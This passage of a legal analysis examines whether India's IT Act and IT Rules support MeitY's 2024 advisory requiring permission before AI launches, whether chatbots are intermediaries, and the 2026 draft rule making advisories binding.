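Section 79(2)(c) of the IT Act looks like the most promising legal basis for the demand. To keep safe harbour, an intermediary must observe due diligence and any other guidelines that the central government may "prescribe". In the Act, "prescribed" means prescribed by rules, and section 87(3) requires the government to lay every rule before both houses of Parliament. The ministry had only sent a letter. Even a prescribed guideline would just be a condition for keeping safe harbour. A company that ignored it could lose its defence against lawsuits over other people's posts, but section 79 would not stop it from launching a chatbot.

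Section 87 lets the government make rules to carry out the Act, and the ministry used it to make the IT Rules. The ministry could have tried to make a permission rule the same way, but that rule would have needed a provision in the Act to carry out. Tripathy called the permission clause arguably an overreach because it aimed at a licensing system for AI that no provision of the Act supports. The Act has one licensing system, for the authorities that issue digital signature certificates, under which the regulator must hear applicants before refusing a licence, but it has nothing similar for AI models.

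Sinha thought the ministry was probably acting under rule 3(1)(b), which requires reasonable efforts to keep users from posting unlawful content. The ministry could argue that testing a model before release is one such effort. That would be a decent argument for expecting companies to test their models, but they can do that without asking the government's permission.

Rule 13 is the only one of the four that mentions advisories, but it lets the government send them to publishers, not intermediaries. The rule is in Part III of the IT Rules, which covers digital news and streaming services. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting administers Part III, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines*. A different ministry sent the March 2024 advisory to AI companies.

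Tripathy compared the permission clause with the US executive order of October 2023, which required AI developers to disclose safety test results to the government but not to get a licence. A similar rule in India would still have needed a legal basis, but it would have shown the ministry which models had undergone little testing, and companies would not have had to wait for approval.

### Is a chatbot an intermediary?

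Most of these provisions concern intermediaries, so the ministry's power over chatbots also depends on whether a chatbot is one. The IT Act's definition covers anyone who handles an electronic record on behalf of another person or provides a service concerning it. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI receives an electronic record and provides a service concerning it. Tripathy treated ChatGPT as an intermediary that the advisory would directly affect.

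The phrase "on behalf of another person" makes it hard to classify a chatbot company as an intermediary. An email provider carries a message that somebody else wrote, whereas a chatbot company's own model composes the answer. If the company acted on the user's behalf simply because the user asked for the answer, a newspaper that answers readers' letters would be an intermediary too.

A company can also meet the definition without getting much protection. Section 79 covers third-party information that an intermediary did not initiate or modify, according to PSA's *Intermediaries*. When the journalist asked Gemini about Modi, Google's model wrote the reply. Calling that reply third-party information would have been hard because nobody else had written it, although Google could have argued that the journalist initiated the exchange and that the model had learned from other people's writing.

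If a chatbot is an intermediary, its company must follow the IT Rules, for example by telling users what they may not post. A company that neglects those duties could lose safe harbour, but safe harbour probably never covered the chatbot's own answers. It would matter more for material that users upload or share through the service.

If a chatbot is not an intermediary, the IT Rules do not apply to it and the ministry has no safe harbour to take away. The company is still subject to ordinary law. If the chatbot outputs a false claim that someone committed fraud, that person could sue the company much as they would sue a newspaper, and the company could not defend itself by saying it had only carried another person's words.

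So the threat of losing safe harbour was a poor way to control Gemini, the product that had caused the row. Google had much more to lose at YouTube, where it hosts other people's videos. Neither classification supports the permission clause, because an intermediary's duties do not include asking the government before launching a product.

The advisory could still affect developers who were not intermediaries. Tripathy expected intermediaries that used these developers' models to pass the duties on to them by contract, asking for warranties, audits and a promise to cover losses. If a large property website wanted to add the Pune company's tenancy chatbot, its lawyers might ask the six-person company for all three. The company could not easily pass the risk on in turn, because it had downloaded an open model and had no supplier to negotiate with.

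In July 2026 a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, asked whether chatbots were intermediaries. The member also asked whether the government planned separate guidelines to distinguish AI systems that only help people reach third-party content from those that generate their own. According to *AI Safe Harbour Rules*, the junior minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that the Act was technology-neutral and that what a service did determined both its status and its eligibility for safe harbour. He said the government would follow the established procedures for any new legislation it thought necessary.

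That answer is legally sound but doesn't much help a company plan. Many chatbots now search the web, quote a page and add their own summary. The law might protect only the quotation, because the summary doesn't look like third-party information, and a company would find out only after somebody sued.

The government has also questioned the status of older services. In September 2026, it challenged Meta's status as an intermediary over advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026).

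### Platforms and posts

The ministry wrote to "intermediaries / platforms", but adding the undefined word "platforms" couldn't extend its powers to companies that weren't intermediaries. Tripathy's example of such a company is an online shop that sells its own stock. People call it a platform, but it doesn't handle records for other sellers. Tripathy expected officials to read "platform" as meaning other kinds of intermediary, such as search engines and marketplaces, and thought a company could challenge any attempt to go further.

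A minister also cannot amend a letter by posting on X. Tripathy wrote that Chandrasekhar's posts had no statutory effect, though they did show what the government was trying to do. After the revision, Tripathy advised all intermediaries, not just the significant ones, to heed the advisory until the ministry formally clarified it. A startup could have shown an official the post and hoped for leniency, but it could not have enforced the exemption. But if the ministry had no power to require permission, startups did not legally need an exemption.

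Chandrasekhar's offer of "insurance" has a similar problem. According to Sinha, Chandrasekhar said in his second post that platforms could protect themselves from liability for harmful or unlawful output by getting permission first. Sinha asked which law allowed the government to offer that protection. Section 79 does not mention permission. If an approved chatbot told customers that a shopkeeper sold stolen phones, the shopkeeper could still sue. The company might cite the approval as evidence that it had been careful, but the ministry could not cancel the shopkeeper's claim.

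Sinha also asked why startups should go without this insurance if it was so useful. The government could have replied that small companies reach fewer people and cause less harm. That is a good reason to exempt them from a burden, but it would be strange to withhold something useful from them for that reason.

### Advice with a warning of prosecution

Lawyers broadly agreed that the advisory was not binding by itself. Sinha wrote that advisories, unlike notifications, have no statutory force and only clarify existing law. Mondaq's *India's IT Ministry issues advisory on AI products* noted that the March letter was not a notification or direction under the parent law. IAPP also said that advisories are not binding rules, but that they are a useful sign of the government's approach.

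Yet the ministry had warned of prosecution. The government replied, as Sinha understood Chandrasekhar's second post, that the advisory repeated criminal provisions and duties that already applied to intermediaries. If so, the warning rested on those laws and the advisory created no new offence.

This reply is convincing for some clauses. According to Tripathy, the duties to keep users from sharing prohibited content and to warn them of the consequences come from rule 3. The election clause also overlaps with the rule's existing ban on misinformation. The bias clause is harder to trace to rule 3. Tripathy thought absolute compliance with that clause would be difficult to ensure, partly because most Indian languages give nouns a grammatical gender, so a model can produce gendered text where a user expects neutral wording. A bias test designed for English would therefore not be enough.

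The reply fails for the permission clause, because no existing duty required permission. Launching a chatbot without the ministry's approval was not an offence, so a prosecutor could not have charged anyone for it.

A company that ignored the letter could still have got into trouble. Tripathy thought the revised advisory might not be binding, but that a company ignoring it might also breach the due diligence duties in the IT Rules, which are binding. If a video site let AI fakes of a candidate spread during the election, for example, the government could argue that the site had not made reasonable efforts to stop them, and use the advisory to show that it had known about the risk.

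This explains why companies took such letters seriously. According to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, companies followed advisories to manage risk, not because a rule made compliance a condition of safe harbour. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) said that platforms could contest advisories or delay acting on them without consequence. That may overstate the freedom of a company that needs the government's goodwill, but it describes the formal position in March 2024.

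### The proposal to make advisories binding

On 30 March 2026 the ministry proposed to change that position (MeitY, *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments*, 2026). Draft rule 3(4) would require an intermediary to "comply with and give effect to" any written advisory, clarification, direction, standard operating procedure, code of practice or guideline from the ministry about the duties in Part II of the IT Rules. Compliance would become part of due diligence, so an intermediary that ignored an advisory could lose safe harbour.

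The ministry called the amendments "clarificatory and procedural in nature", but Azdhan (2026) wrote in *Draft IT Rules explained*, MediaNama's explainer of 31 March, that the ministry was proposing significant changes to the regulation of online content. Azdhan's description fits rule 3(4) better. The ministry said it wanted to make its directions more enforceable, which would be unnecessary if companies already had to obey them. The proposal is therefore fairly good evidence that the 2024 advisory was not binding.

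Under the draft's four safeguards, each instruction must be in writing, specify its legal basis, state whom it covers and what they have to do, and be consistent with the IT Act and the IT Rules.

The March 1 advisory would have failed this test. It was in writing, but it gave no legal basis for requiring permission. It covered "all intermediaries / platforms" without explaining who counted as a platform or how companies should apply.

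The ministry could fix most of these faults by citing rule 3(1)(b), defining the companies it meant, attaching an application form and describing permission as a way to carry out the duty to make reasonable efforts. The requirement's legality would then depend on what "consistent" means. If an advisory only has to avoid contradicting the Act, a permission requirement might survive, since the Act doesn't forbid one. The requirement should still fail if the Act has to support what the advisory demands.

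JSA (2026) pointed out that a company could challenge an overreaching direction under Article 226 of the Constitution, which lets people ask a High Court to review government action. Until now, a company could ignore a doubtful advisory and wait for the government to act. Under the draft rule, it would have to obey, go to court or risk losing its safe harbour. The Pune company probably couldn't afford a lawsuit, though Google could.

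### Could the ministry adopt such a rule?

Sarkar and colleagues argue that the draft rule itself goes beyond the IT Act. They accept that the government may make rules about the steps that due diligence requires. But they object that rule 3(4) would make all future instructions from the ministry binding, whatever they contained, without describing any steps itself.

Critics rely partly on the Bombay High Court's decision in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024). The court held that section 87 did not give the government the power to create a fact-check unit whose findings of falsehood would have affected what intermediaries could safely host. The precedent helps the critics, but the fact-check unit would have judged particular statements, while rule 3(4) covers instructions on how to carry out existing duties.

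Their second argument is that the government would have to lay rule 3(4) before both houses of Parliament, but not the advisories that the rule would make binding. The ministry could answer that an advisory merely explains rules that Parliament has already had the chance to examine. That answer works for a letter explaining what a prominent label looks like, but not for one like the March 1 advisory, which added a duty found nowhere in the rules.

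Sarkar and colleagues also argue that under section 79 the government should send an intermediary a notice about specific content, not general instructions to a whole class of companies. This argument is less persuasive. Notices about unlawful content do work that way, but section 79(2)(c) separately allows the government to prescribe guidelines, which are normally general.

Their most practical criticism is that the draft rule would not require the ministry to publish its advisories. Startups had already faced that problem in March 2024. Under the rule, a company could at least argue that a letter it had never seen did not properly specify whom it covered. A duty to publish would be simpler, and the ministry could add one to the rule in a single sentence.

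Rights groups objected too. The Internet Freedom Foundation said the ministry would gain sweeping power to issue binding instruments not anchored in law, according to ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms’ compliance with advisories, SOPs*. Amnesty International (2026) criticised the government for proposing more amendments while court petitions against the IT Rules were still pending. Sinha had counted 17 such petitions in March 2024.

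India's proposed rules would add advisories to an intermediary's duties and keep its existing duty to act on court orders and government notices. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) described the change differently, saying intermediaries would have to follow advisories "instead of a court order or a government notification".

The ministry gave the public until 14 April to comment and promised not to disclose the submissions to anyone, which it said would let people speak freely. Keeping them secret also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the ministry has taken the objections into account.

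### Still a draft

On 22 August 2026, Hindustan Times still described rule 3(4) as a proposed rule, and an official said the ministry might notify it separately from the other amendments. The amendments that took effect in February 2026 are a different set, on synthetic content. Some legal commentary prematurely treats rule 3(4) as already in force. Mondaq's *Tightening the safe harbour* says the provision "legally binds intermediaries", and JSA wrote in April that following advisories had become an express due diligence obligation.

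The ministry has kept sending advisories. In October 2026 it urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content during protests and asked for labels, added context and awareness campaigns, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). It also said that any action platforms took had to comply with the IT Act and the IT Rules. If such an advisory were binding, a platform unsure whether a protester's video was misleading would have a strong reason to remove it, since the platform could lose its safe harbour by leaving it up.

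Binding advisories could also help users. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reports that early in December the ministry asked platforms to show affected users the government's takedown notices, including the alleged violation. The request did not cover blocking orders, which the government issues under a separate power, section 69A of the IT Act. A user who receives the notice can see what the government objects to and has something to challenge. Under draft rule 3(4), a platform that withheld the notice could lose safe harbour.
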